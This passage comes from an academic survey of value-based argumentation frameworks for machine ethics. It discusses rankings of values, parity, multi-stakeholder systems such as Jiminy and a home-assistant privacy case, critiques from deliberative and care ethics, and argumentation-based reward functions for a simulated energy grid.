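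Partial orders, which CAVA also uses, have a less obvious drawback when a machine makes several decisions in a row. Suppose the program has secured L+ for Nora. It may exchange L+ for V, since neither is better, and later exchange V for L for the same reason. Each exchange is permissible by itself, but Nora ends up with £500 a year less and nothing in return. The program can avoid this by keeping a record of the options it has given up and rejecting any option worse than one of them. A VAF evaluates each graph separately, so the designer has to add that record outside the VAF.

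### Arguing about the order

A designer can let people argue about a ranking instead of fixing it in advance. Modgil and Bench-Capon do this by allowing an argument to attack an attack. In their example, one person argues that London will be dry because the BBC forecasts sunshine, and another that it will be wet because CNN forecasts rain. The first adds that the BBC is more trustworthy, which blocks the CNN argument's attack on the BBC argument without rejecting the CNN argument itself. The second replies that statistics show CNN is more accurate, and that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. This preference for statistics settles which source to prefer, so the argument for rain wins.

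The same method works for values. Telling the doctor and keeping quiet attack each other. "Health outranks privacy" attacks the attack on telling the doctor, and "privacy outranks health" attacks the attack on keeping quiet. The two rankings also attack each other. Without further arguments, there are two preferred extensions, each containing one action and the ranking that favours it.

This leaves room for a claim of parity, although Modgil and Bench-Capon do not discuss one. A designer could add the argument "neither value outranks the other" and let it attack both claims about ranking. If nothing defeats this argument, there are still two preferred extensions, but neither contains a ranking. The robot would still have no reason to prefer one action, but it could explain that the values are on a par instead of citing a ranking that nobody holds, and Ines could dispute that explanation.

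Modgil and Bench-Capon also show how to turn these frameworks back into ordinary ones. They insert two helper arguments, "A is not accepted" and "A defeats B", between an argument A and its target B. A claim about ranking then attacks "A defeats B" instead of the arrow from A to B. Existing programs can solve the result, and comparing values in pairs adds a modest number of arguments. Five values need 20 arguments of the form "this value outranks that one", compared with 120 if every complete order had its own argument.

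The translation improves a debating game. In earlier versions, a speaker sometimes had to endorse a ranking to defend an argument that every ranking supports. In the improved version, the speaker can propose that life outranks property. If the opponent answers that property outranks life, the speaker can withdraw the proposal and use that answer to win. People who cannot rank the two values can therefore still defend an argument that holds under either ranking.

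None of this produces a ranking of values when there is no reason to put one above another. If Nora has already considered everything relevant to security and creativity, she will have nothing new to add at another level of argument.

### Ranking cases instead of values

Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, compares whole cases using a case model, which is a list of mutually exclusive cases with a preference order over them. A conclusion follows presumptively from some facts if some case fits both and ranks at least as high as every other case that fits the facts.

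One of Verheij's examples compares a case of driving for maximum speed with a case of driving for maximum safety. If the speed case ranks higher, a driver should presumably maximise speed. If the cases tie, "maximise speed" and "maximise safety" each follow separately, but their combination does not, since no case contains both. The comparison concerns speed and safety in these circumstances, so another pair of cases, with a child near the road, could be ordered differently without any change to a general ranking of values.

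Verheij also shows how such judgements develop, using New York cases about which state's or country's law applies to an accident. Until 1959, the courts in his series applied the law of the place where the accident happened. In 1961 a court made an exception for a New York passenger who died in a plane crash in Massachusetts. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), a court weighed the case's connections with each place and applied New York law to two New Yorkers who had crashed in Ontario. Verheij ranks *Babcock* above the earlier cases, so the new approach presumptively applies to accidents from then on. The model shows what follows from this ranking, but Verheij could enter it only after the judges had made their decision.

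Case models still cannot represent Nora's choice. Verheij requires the order to be total and transitive, so any two cases must be tied or ranked. If L and V tie and L+ is better than L, then L+ must also be better than V. If a designer dropped the requirement that every pair be comparable, the definition would still support both conclusions when two cases tie, but it would support neither when they are unrelated, because neither case would be at least as good as the other. The model could then distinguish equality from incomparability even without a third option, which a VAF cannot do, but it would give no advice on the hard choice.

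### Do people reason like a VAF?

These repairs assume that people's acceptance of arguments depends on both the attacks and the ranking. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* tests this assumption in four experiments. The participants were 256 students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, none with a background in logic or argumentation theory.

The first experiment used a version of the insulin case in which Martina takes Carla's insulin. Its 64 participants matched arguments A to D to the right to life or the right to property, compared the two rights, marked which arguments were incompatible or defeated one another, and chose the winners. In the second experiment, 62 participants rated each right from 1 to 10 and were invited to add missing arguments. The researchers then compared several ways of predicting which arguments each person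 would accept. Some applied the VAF rules using that person's own labels, defeats and preferences, while others used only the values and ignored the attacks.

The third experiment gave 56 students two arguments about a criminal trial. One was that X should be convicted because the evidence shows he was responsible. The other was that the evidence was obtained illegally and so cannot be used to convict him.

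| Experiment | Correct predictions from the VAF | Correct predictions from values alone |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin, rights compared directly | 69.6% | 71.9% |
| Insulin, rights rated from 1 to 10 | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Illegally obtained evidence | 49.1% | 59.8% |

The insulin results do not show that attacks are irrelevant, because the two methods did about equally well in the first experiment and the VAF did better in the second. The trial gives stronger evidence for that claim. As intended, 70% of participants agreed that the argument about illegality attacks the argument for conviction, and only 18% saw an attack in the other direction. Nothing defeats the argument about illegality, so in a VAF every audience should accept it, but only 27% chose it as the sole winner and another 14% chose both arguments. Of nine participants who labelled the arguments as expected and ranked evidence above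 legality, eight accepted only the argument for conviction, whereas the VAF predicts that they would accept both.

In a fourth experiment, 74 students received two versions of a longer trial dispute, identical in structure but with "convict" and "acquit" exchanged. The VAF again implied that every audience should accept the argument about illegal evidence, but only about 39% of the students did. No student's answers matched the predicted set exactly in both versions. About a fifth of the students also ranked evidence and legality differently between versions, usually going from unequal to equal or the reverse. These changes tended to favour the defendant, though the samples were small. A designer who asks people for their ranking only once may therefore get an answer that depends on the example.

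The wording of the questions probably explains some of this. The researchers asked which arguments "win", and people may reasonably name one winner even if they think a losing argument has some force. In the fourth experiment, acceptance rates for the three arguments add up to little more than 100%, so most participants seem to have named just one. The questionnaires also had no option for parity, so some of the 48% who called evidence and legality equally important in the third experiment may have meant that they couldn't rank the two.

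The researchers do not think the results refute VAFs as a norm, since people often reason badly. That defence is fair in general, but the experiments point to two faults that it doesn't excuse. In the insulin case, nothing attacks argument D, that Martina need not replace the insulin, so a VAF accepts it under every ranking. Yet only 1% of participants chose it in the first experiment and 4% in the second. Of the 19 people in the second who added arguments or comments, 11 objected to D or argued that Martina must replace the insulin. One pointed out that Carla's life would also be in danger if she ran out. These people were not breaking the VAF's rules, because the graph had left out their objection.

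The trial shows a fault in the rule itself. For an audience that ranks evidence first, a VAF accepts both "convict him on this evidence" and "this evidence cannot be used to convict him". People were right not to accept both, though a lawyer would say that many rejected the wrong one. Preferring one value may explain why an attack fails, but the two claims remain incompatible. ASPIC+ handles this case better, as it did the stolen book, because the argument about illegality is an undercutting attack.

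Even when a VAF's conclusion is right and people's judgments are wrong, the mismatch matters if a machine claims to represent those people. A robot that told Ines "you would accept this, given your values" would be predicting her judgment, and such predictions were right about half the time in the trial experiment.

### Leaving the order open

A designer who doubts any single ranking of values can try every ranking and act only on the arguments that are accepted under all of them. This approach particularly suits Broome's view that "better" is vague, because we can treat each complete ranking as one way of making "better" precise and accept whatever holds under all of them.

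The drawback is that deciding whether an argument survives under some ranking, or under all of them, is hard in general. Dunne and Bench-Capon prove this in *Complexity in Value-Based Argument Systems* by turning a standard logic problem into a VAF. The problem is to decide whether each variable in a list of clauses can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or not z", is satisfied.

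The proof starts from a puzzle that asks whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. For each variable, it uses a circle of four arguments that alternate between two values. Ranking one value higher leaves the first and third arguments standing, and ranking the other higher leaves the second and fourth, so choosing a ranking amounts to setting the variable to true or false. Each clause becomes an argument that attacks a final argument, and a surviving argument from a circle can defeat the clause's argument if that setting satisfies the clause. The final argument survives under some ranking exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast way to check this for every value-based argumentation framework (VAF) would also solve all these puzzles quickly, and nobody has found one.

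Keeping the graph simple helps only in some cases. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider, 2011) shows that both problems remain hard even if no value has more than two arguments and only one attack joins arguments with the same value. The paper also gives fast methods for some graphs, including those with at most two arguments per value whose arguments can be divided into two groups with no attacks inside either group.

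Asking the user only about the pair of values that decides the matter would take fewer questions. Dunne and Bench-Capon call a pair critical if an argument can survive when the first value ranks above the second, but never when the order is reversed. Checking whether a pair is critical is probably harder still, because it requires finding one ranking with the first value higher in which the argument survives, and proving that it survives in no ranking with the second value higher. Dunne and Bench-Capon conclude that the effort is unlikely to be worthwhile.

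These results describe the worst case. With four values there are only 24 rankings, and a computer can try them all immediately. Dunne and Bench-Capon add that a real dispute usually involves only a few audiences, so a program can check those audiences' rankings and ignore the rest. A designer should often do this even when checking every ranking would be fast, because the full set includes rankings that nobody holds, such as tidiness above life, and one absurd ranking can rule out an argument that every actual person would accept.

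Even so, the method does not help Nora where she most needs it. If two actions conflict directly and each promotes a different value, each wins under only one ranking of those values. Checking every ranking can rule out L, because L+ beats it whenever more pay ranks above less, but it cannot settle the choice between L+ and V.

### Chang's proposal for machines

Chang thinks that failing to represent such choices is a central problem in AI design. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports a talk at Oxford in February 2025 in which Chang described two fundamental mistakes about human values. One is to give machines measurable stand-ins instead of the values themselves. The other is to assume that if two options are not equal, one must be better. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), she told Cherwell that this assumption may hold for lengths and weights but not for values.

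In the New Statesman (2021), Chang objected that AI typically treats values as quantities. She argued that the pleasure of playing with a puppy and the joy of holding one's newborn child cannot be measured in the same units. VAFs avoid part of this criticism because they rank values without measuring them. The rest still applies because their rule can record that one value outranks another but treats all other relations between values alike.

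Chang's remedy is the Parity Model, a project with a UKRI Systemic AI Safety grant, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*. The machine would handle choices in which one option is better and stop for human input when options are on a par. In her wider theory, a person whose options are on a par can commit to one and so give herself a new reason for it. If Nora commits to music, she then has more reason to be a violinist than a solicitor. The machine would use her commitment in similar choices later.

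The writer Stephen Downes objects that it is unclear what human values are, and that deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities, as people do. The first point is a problem for anyone who wants to align a machine with human values, including Chang. The second doesn't answer her argument, because a system can consider thousands of possibilities and still put them on one scale at the end, which is the step she criticises.

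The objection that a machine must recognise parity before it can stop is harder to answer. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once cannot identify incommensurable options because of how they work. In a VAF, two preferred extensions may indicate parity, but a forgotten preference produces the same result. A program could distinguish the two cases by slightly improving one option and asking again. If Nora chooses the improved option every time, the originals were probably close to equal. If she still hesitates, they may be on a par, or she may need more information about both.

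Stopping to ask also has drawbacks. The robot that finds Ines on the floor cannot always wait for someone to choose between her privacy and her health, and the delay may itself favour one side. For small matters, such as which of two good songs to play, asking would be a nuisance. A tired carer who presses "tell the doctor" just to clear the screen has hardly made a commitment in Chang's sense. If the robot stores that answer as a reason for later cases, it will treat a choice made for convenience as part of Ines's values.

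Chang developed her account for a single person or authority weighing options. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies it to AI projects that affect several groups, and calls for debate among those groups. Nora can commit herself to music because she is deciding about her own life. But Ines may commit herself to privacy and Paul to her safety, and each may have a good reason. The robot must then choose between their commitments, and parity gives it no basis for deciding whose should count.

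## Whose point of view the arguments express

Suppose Ines ranks privacy above safety, her son Paul ranks safety above privacy, and the care-home robot has to decide whether to tell her doctor about a fall. A VAF treats mother and son as two audiences of one graph, so the robot can work out that Ines would accept keeping quiet and that Paul would accept telling. But a VAF has no rule for turning the two results into one decision. A designer also chose the graph's arguments for both of them. If Ines thinks her son's peace of mind has no place in the discussion, she cannot remove the argument that appeals to it, only rank its value low.

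### Private filters on premises

Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, let people differ earlier, in the premises they are willing to argue from. Each person has a limit for each value and gives each premise a weight for each value. A premise passes the person's filter only if its weight for every value reaches that value's limit. If the person has no view, a question mark replaces the number and the premise passes the test for that value.

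In *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*, Zurek and Wyner (2022) use coffee to explain the limits. Someone who cares little about taste has a low limit and drinks both good and bad coffee, while someone who cares a lot has a high limit and refuses bad coffee. So the more a person cares about a value, the fewer premises she accepts.

When a premise fails, the program removes it from that person's knowledge base, adds its negation, and drops any defeasible rule that uses it. It keeps axioms, because two people with contradictory axioms could never argue about them. The program then finds each person's grounded extension. Arguments that appear in everyone's extension count as jointly accepted.

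A filter can represent a person's refusal to admit an argument, which a ranking cannot do. Wallner and colleagues mention the argument that we should kill half of humanity to avoid overpopulation. A person can accept its premises and its rule and still deny that it is a legitimate argument. In a VAF, it would enter the graph, and another argument would have to defeat it for it to be rejected.

But a filter also lets people discard premises they would rather not accept, since Zurek and Wyner designed it to model motivated reasoning. Suppose it is true that Ines hates being filmed, but this premise fails her son's filter. The program then adds "Ines does not hate being filmed" to his premises. Nothing in his framework attacks this false premise, so it enters his grounded extension and he accepts it.

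Joint acceptance has a weakness too, which an example from Wallner and colleagues brings out when adapted to the care home. There are four premises:

- a: being filmed at night is degrading.
- b: the cameras cost more than they save.
- c: the home should film residents at night.
- d: the camera in Ines's room should stay off.

Both a and b rule out c, and c rules out d. Ines's filter removes b, because she won't discuss her dignity in terms of money. Her son's filter removes a. Each still has one argument against filming, so each accepts d. They agree to leave the camera off but share no reason for it, so d is the only argument in their joint set. That set is not admissible, because it contains no reply if the manager proposes filming. Their agreement would end if cameras became cheaper.

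People often live with agreements like this, and a robot can act on one, but explaining it is harder. Wallner and colleagues keep the filters private because we often don't know which values shaped another person's arguments. That is realistic, but it leaves an auditor without the readable ranking of values that made a VAF attractive.

### An adviser for each stakeholder

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes the first version of the Jiminy architecture, using the example of a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The system can take no action, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The family, the manufacturer and the law each supply norms, and the resulting arguments have two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against. To choose between them, the system uses a single given ranking of values,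 which belongs to none of the three parties in particular and places legality at the top and health at the bottom. This ranking selects calling the police under one way of comparing sets of values, and leaves both options open under another.

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, drop the global ranking. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a set of norms written in advance because the real stakeholders cannot be on call. Some norms state duties, some state what counts as what, and some state permissions that act as exceptions. The system looks for conflicting duties at four levels and can stop at the first level that has none:

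1. It evaluates each stakeholder's arguments separately and compares the resulting duties.
2. It puts everyone's arguments into one graph, where they can defeat one another.
3. It pools the norms, so that one argument can combine norms from several stakeholders.
4. It applies its own rules about which stakeholder has priority in which circumstances.

In the main example, a smart speaker made by a company registered in Norway collects data and finds signs of a grave danger to society. Under the law's norms, the device must comply with the law, and companies doing business in Norway must follow the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The user's norms are to protect privacy and report grave dangers. The manufacturer's norms are to collect data without permission when there is a danger, and to treat a company registered in Norway as doing business there.

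| Level | Duties that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | For the law, comply with the law; for the user, protect privacy; for the manufacturer, collect data without permission |
| 2 | Either collect data without permission and report the danger, or protect privacy |
| 3 | Comply with the law, follow the GDPR and report; or collect without permission and report; or protect privacy and follow the GDPR |
| 4 | Comply with the law, follow the GDPR and report the danger |

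Pooling the norms makes things worse here, increasing the options from two to three, because the manufacturer's norm about registration combines with the law's norm about the GDPR to produce a duty that neither avatar could derive alone. But pooling helps when Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a legal permission not to protect privacy. The third level then leaves only one option, which is to comply with the law and report.

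At the fourth level, the law outranks the manufacturer because the device collects data, and the user because there is a danger. Liao and colleagues take these priority rules as given, but they add a safeguard against stakeholders who promote themselves. Suppose the manufacturer has priority in emergencies and classifies every odd noise as an emergency. The system must settle whether there is an emergency before it applies the priority, so the manufacturer cannot use its priority to win that argument. Somebody still had to decide that the manufacturer should have priority in emergencies.

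The stakeholders also share a vocabulary and a list of which statements conflict. The user supplied both "protect privacy" and "report the danger" to their avatar but did not choose between them. Privacy prevails at the first level only because, in the shared list, privacy attacks reporting and not the reverse.

Writing an avatar also takes work. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, observes that people often have to write the norms by hand and that finding their exceptions may be even harder. The thesis offers an algorithm that extracts the reasons for such exceptions from data. Either way, an avatar of Ines would express what somebody had expected, before she fell, that she would say.

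### A secret cigarette

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues put everyone's reasons into one graph and compare their strength directly. They reject using only the arguments that everyone accepts, which they consider too cautious. If a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or turn and get scratched, there may be no action that both the pedestrian and the owner accept, even though the car should obviously turn.

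The framework follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an action is permissible if we can justify it by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. An objection counts only if it is personal (it concerns the interests of somebody affected), individual (it does not rest on a total across many people) and generic (anyone in the same position could raise it).

In their example, a home assistant knows that one person, here called Alex, has secretly smoked a cigarette. Bea, who may be his partner, is talking to the assistant, and it has to decide whether to tell her. These are the weights that the news has for each of them:

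| Value | Alex | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The program then works as follows:

1. *It filters the reasons.* The limit is 2 for both people and both values, so only Bea's privacy reason fails. Each reason passes or fails by itself, whereas in Wallner and colleagues' system a premise has to pass for every value.
2. *It takes the facts as axioms.* The information is Alex's, Bea would receive it, and Alex has not consented.
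3. *It builds the arguments.* A person has a privacy concern if the information is his and would go to someone else. If he also finds it sensitive, he has an argument against disclosure, unless he has consented. This gives Alex his argument. A person who would receive the information and cares about autonomy has an argument for disclosure, because knowing more helps her make her own choices. This gives Bea hers. Alex's autonomy reason passed the filter but supports nothing, since he would not receive any information.
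4. *It compares the weights.* Alex's argument weighs 3 and Bea's weighs 2. His defeats hers, hers does not defeat his, and the assistant keeps quiet.

If Bea's weight for autonomy rises from 2 to 4, her argument defeats Alex's and the assistant tells her about the cigarette, even though the facts and the rules are the same. Alex could respond with a 5. If the scale ends at 5, Bea can match him. Each argument then defeats the other, so the grounded extension contains neither and the assistant has no verdict. A person who reports her feelings honestly can therefore lose to one who exaggerates.

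Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that people could control which arguments win in this way. They expect that in practice designers will assign the weights, or a system will infer them from context. Bea could then no longer type in a 4, but the designer would decide how much her objection weighs.

Scanlon's requirement that objections be generic suggests a different solution. The weight could be tied to a position, such as that of a person whose partner is hiding something from her, and be the same for everyone in that position. Bea could not inflate such a weight. But the shared weight would be wrong for her if her father had died of lung cancer, and the framework uses each person's own assessment so that people can differ.

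### Comparing weights between people

Weights may not be comparable even when people report them honestly. Alex's 3 is greater than Bea's 2 only if both use the scale in the same way, and nothing in the table shows that they do. Economists have worried about this at least since 1932, when Lionel Robbins denied that any observation could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's.

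One possible remedy is to give everybody the same total. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the importance of each value to an agent by weights that add up to 1. Those weights describe an agent's general priorities, not how strongly one piece of news affects a value, but a designer might be tempted to treat the cigarette table in the same way:

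- Alex's privacy reason becomes 3/5, or 0.60.
- Bea's autonomy reason becomes 2/3, or about 0.67.

The verdict reverses, and the assistant tells Bea. It reverses again if the designer adds health to the table, with a weight of 1 for Alex and 3 for Bea. Both totals are then 6, so Alex's privacy reason weighs 0.50 and Bea's autonomy reason 0.33, although no argument mentions health. Equal totals don't prevent manipulation either. In the original table, Bea could give her autonomy reason the highest possible weight by reducing her weight for privacy, which she has no use for, from 1 to 0.

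Another approach separates how far an option serves a value from how much the value matters. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that people could reach an acceptable consensus on the first, and lets the second differ between agents. This would help Alex and Bea if they agreed on how far telling would invade his privacy, but they may well disagree about whether a secret cigarette limits Bea's autonomy at all.

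The most practical option is probably to tie each grade to familiar cases. For example, a 1 for privacy might mean that a colleague learns your shoe size, and a 3 that somebody reads your diary aloud. Such a scale is good enough for the pedestrian and the scratched car, where the gap is enormous, but too rough to separate a 3 from a 2 reliably, so a cautious designer would treat the cigarette case as a tie.

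Some considerations get no weight because the framework excludes them. Suppose Alex threw the cigarette into a pond and killed the newts. If no person minds, nobody has a personal objection. Scanlon does not deny that such harms matter, since his theory covers only what people owe to one another. A household machine also has to make decisions outside that area, so it needs another source of reasons.

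The ban on adding up objections is a more deliberate choice. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful shocks, during a World Cup match that millions are watching. We should free him at once, however many viewers miss the end of the match. Comparing objections one at a time gives this result, and adding them up might not. But the same method keeps a television on at midnight if one resident's wish to have it on has a weight of 3 and thirty others' wishes to sleep have a weight of 2 each. And if a rescuer can save either one person or five others, all with equal objections, the arguments defeat one another and the framework doesn't settle whom to save. Scanlon himself allows the greater number to break such a tie, and a designer could add a rule for that.

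### When there is no middle ground

People who cannot compare their weights might still find statements they can both live with. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, study people who state preferences such as "I prefer saving one adult and four children to saving two adults, three children and three dogs". They assume that each person compares options feature by feature, or by groups of features, starting with the most important. A set of statements is a middle ground if it meets five conditions:

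1. It is consistent, and it is not something that would be true whatever people preferred.
2. If all the original statements are consistent together, it is equivalent to all of them combined.
3. Each statement in it is compatible with every single statement that anyone made.
4. Each statement in it follows from what at least one person said.
5. No stronger set meets the other four conditions.

George and Ozaki prove that a middle ground may not exist. In a version of their counterexample, an afternoon can include the garden, company, both or neither. Ines says that the garden alone is at least as good as both, and her son says the same of company alone. In this model an extra feature never makes an option worse, so Ines's statement implies that only the garden matters, and her son's implies that only company does. Every informative statement that follows from one of these views contradicts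 the other, so nothing can meet both conditions 3 and 4.

Yet an afternoon in the garden with company tops both their rankings, tied with the option each of them named. The robot could arrange it and neither would object. The statement that having both features is at least as good as having one doesn't help find a middle ground, because it is true for everyone and condition 1 excludes it. So a robot that finds no middle ground between people's statements should still look for an option they would all accept.

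There may also be more than one middle ground. Suppose Ines prefers the garden to television and soup to sandwiches, and her son has the opposite preferences. "The garden with soup is better than television with sandwiches" follows from Ines's preferences. It is compatible with her son's preference for television, because someone with that preference might like soup and care more about lunch, and it is similarly compatible with his preference for sandwiches. It conflicts only with the two preferences together, but condition 3 checks them one at a time. The opposite statement qualifies in the same way, so there are at least two middle grounds, and each satisfies both of one person's preferences and neither of the other's. George and Ozaki acknowledge that a middle ground can oppose a person's preferences taken as a collection. A machine that reported either result as a compromise would mislead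 the person whose preferences were not met.

### Is a point of view made of arguments?

All these systems assume that people's points of view come as arguments, norms or preferences. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young questioned a similar assumption about democratic debate in "Communication and the Other" (1996). She argued that debate favours people who have learned to speak in a general, orderly and dispassionate way, and she wanted to make room for greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. In one of her examples, students who use wheelchairs ask their university to remove obstacles, and make their case largely by describing their daily lives. The stories help other students understand that they cannot fully share the experience, without enabling them to adopt the wheelchair users' point of view.

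Lynn Sanders, in "Against Deliberation" (1997), stressed that people deliberate with unequal standing, citing research on American juries in which higher-status people tended to talk more and have more influence. As an alternative, she proposed testimony, in which people state their own perspective without first having to show that it serves a common purpose.

A formal graph partly addresses this complaint because it doesn't record a speaker's accent, confidence or length of speech, so an argument from the quietest resident can defeat the director's. But this equality applies only to arguments that someone has written down. If a designer consults the director and guesses what the residents think, the formal rule will evaluate those guesses in the same way as the director's actual arguments.

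Defenders of argumentation may also reply that designers can include testimony as a premise. Suppose Ines says that when staff discuss her pad at lunch, she feels like a piece of furniture. The designer enters "Ines reports feeling degraded", with a defeasible rule from the report to the fact. This works well for reports of harm. It gives the robot a reason that only Ines could supply, and an auditor can find it in the graph.

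However, a nurse could undercut the rule by objecting that Ines is confused and her reports are unreliable. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. A graph cannot prevent this injustice, but it can expose it. At a meeting, people may simply stop listening to Ines, whereas in the graph somebody has to enter the objection, and her son can attack it.

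A more serious loss happens before anything enters the graph, when the designer keeps the point she took from the story and leaves out the rest. If the story could have changed her view of what matters, she needed to hear it before she chose the values and the rules. She can attach a recording of the story to the premise so that later readers may notice what she missed, but the program will use only the premise.

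Fricker also describes people who lack the concept they need to explain their experience. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and left after a professor repeatedly harassed her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could not name her reason for leaving, so she called it personal and lost her claim. The term "sexual harassment" came into use soon afterwards, when women compared experiences like hers. Before then, an argument citing sexual harassment would have been missing from any graph, even one Wood drew herself.

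Marcos-Vidal and colleagues say that their framework does not discover new values and that its starting list limits what it covers. Suppose that, after her father's death, Alex promised Bea to stop smoking. Bea's real complaint is betrayal, but the table offers only privacy and autonomy. She may then raise her weight for autonomy to 4 because she has no other way to express how much this matters. The program could not distinguish her from someone manipulating it.

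Adding trust to the list would solve Bea's problem, and designers can keep extending a list as people point out gaps, but someone has to name each missing value first. Until then, a designer could allow an objection with no value attached, which would record that something is missing. The program could not weigh the objection, but it could at least withhold its verdict.

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul raises a problem that better vocabulary does not solve. Suppose Nora is deciding whether to have a child. On Paul's view, she cannot know beforehand what it would be like for her, and the experience may change what she cares about. A VAF can represent Nora now and Nora as a mother as two audiences. She ranks music above family now, but she might reverse the order as a mother. Whichever choice she makes, she will probably end up with a ranking that supports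 it, so neither ranking is a neutral basis for the decision.

Testimony from parents helps only a little. The framework can include "Most parents are glad they had children" as a premise, but their gladness comes partly from rankings that parenthood gave them. It is evidence of what Nora would think later, but it doesn't show whose ranking should count today. Richard Pettigrew replies that a person can assign probabilities to her possible future values and decide on that basis. This helps her handle uncertainty about what she will value, but she still has to decide how much weight her present and future selves deserve.

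Care ethicists object to the demand that reasons be general. The psychologist Carol Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) describes two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, discussing Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he cannot afford. Jake says that Heinz should steal it because a life is worth more than money. A VAF with life ranked above property applies the same reasoning to Hal's insulin. Amy worries that Heinz might go to prison and leave his wife alone when she next falls ill. She thinks the couple should talk to the pharmacist and find another way to pay.

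An encoder can reply that Amy's concern for the marriage is another argument and that a generic position can include relationships. Instead of "a partner", Bea can be "a partner to whom someone made a promise after a bereavement". This captures a good deal, and generality has a moral purpose because it protects people whom nobody present loves. But each added detail makes the position fit fewer people, until it describes only Bea and is no longer generic.

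Amy also rejected the choice that Jake accepted, and adding more arguments for and against stealing the drug would not have produced her answer. In the cigarette case, the assistant could urge Alex to tell Bea himself, which might meet Bea's objection without overriding Alex's. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues note that their framework evaluates a single action and gives a one-shot verdict. The program will therefore consider this option only if someone has thought to enter it.

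## Turning accepted arguments into a reward or a choice

In the cigarette case, the home assistant can act directly on the surviving argument, which favours either telling Bea or keeping quiet. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, needs a number instead. The program, called an agent, observes a situation, acts, and receives a number called a reward. After many repetitions, it learns to choose the actions that bring the highest total reward over time. The agent receives the reward without the reasons behind it, so a moral consideration that doesn't change the reward cannot affect what the agent learns.

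### A graph for each value

In *AJAR*, Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues (2023) use argumentation frameworks to compute rewards for learning agents in a simulated energy grid. Each agent runs a household, an office or a school, and decides how much energy to consume, store, give away or trade. The simulation uses four values: affordability, environmental sustainability, inclusiveness (similar comfort for everyone) and security of supply (enough energy for one's own comfort). Each value has its own argumentation graph, in which an argument can count for the agent's action, count against it, or only attack other arguments.

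After every action, the program calculates the reward in four steps:

1. It removes the arguments that do not apply to the situation, along with their attacks.
2. It finds the grounded extension of each remaining graph.
3. It counts the surviving arguments for and against the action, and turns the counts into a score for each value.
4. It combines the four scores into one reward.

The appendix *Argumentation graphs* in Chaput's thesis works through an example for affordability. A building has bought a lot of energy, but it is very comfortable and has made money overall. It has not consumed too much from the local grid, so the program removes the arguments about overconsumption. The arguments "good comfort" and "positive payoff" then defeat the arguments about buying energy. This leaves two of the graph's three favourable arguments and no unfavourable ones.

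One of those two is "positive payoff" and the other is "bias". EthicsAI's *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.argumentation.env_sustain*, part of the public code for the simulation, has three bias arguments in the sustainability graph, two for the action and one against. Their conditions are always true, and their only description is "this is a bias". They adjust the score as a constant does in a formula, and an auditor will find no moral reason behind them.

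Keeping a separate graph for each value lets a designer add or remove a value without redrawing the other graphs. But an argument about affordability then can't attack one about sustainability, as it could in a value-based framework, so conflicts between values are resolved by arithmetic instead.

### Two ways of counting

Chaput's thesis chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* compares several formulas for the third step. Let *p* and *c* be the numbers of surviving arguments for and against the action, and let *P* and *C* be the numbers of such arguments in the whole graph. Two of the formulas are:

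- *Simple ratio:* *p* / (*p* + *c*), or 0.5 if both counts are zero.
- *Graded score:* 0.5 + 0.5 × *p*/*P* − 0.5 × *c*/*C*.

The building in the affordability example scores 1 on the simple ratio and about 0.83 on the graded score. For a graph with four arguments on each side, the formulas give:

| Surviving arguments | Simple ratio | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for, 0 against | 1 | 1 |
| 3 for, 0 against | 1 | 0.875 |
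| 1 for, 0 against | 1 | 0.625 |
| 4 for, 1 against | 0.8 | 0.875 |
| 0 for, 1 against | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0 for, 3 against | 0 | 0.125 |

The simple ratio gives 1 for both three and four favourable arguments, so an agent with three has no incentive to earn a fourth. It also ranks an action with one argument for it and none against above an action with four for and one against, while the graded score ranks them the other way round. Two agents, each trained with a different one of these formulas, could therefore behave differently even if they learned from the same graph with the same arguments accepted.

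A different weakness of the graded score is that it reaches 1 only when all the favourable arguments hold at once. If two of the four exclude each other, no action can score more than 0.875. Adding a fifth favourable argument that rarely applies would also lower the score for the original four from 1 to 0.9, even if the agent behaved the same way.

### Improvements the reward does not register

An argument either applies or doesn't, so an agent can improve without its reward changing. Suppose an argument in favour of the agent applies only if the agent consumes at most 10% more than the average. If the agent cuts its excess from 20% to 12%, the argument still doesn't apply and the reward stays the same. Because the agent learns by comparing rewards, it has no reason to keep reducing its consumption.

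A numerical formula avoids this. If the average is 100 units, a designer could set the reward to 110 minus the agent's consumption. The reward then rises from −10 to −2 as consumption falls from 120 units to 112. (The chapter's own version subtracts the other way round, which as a reward would encourage overconsumption, so formulas have their dangers too.)

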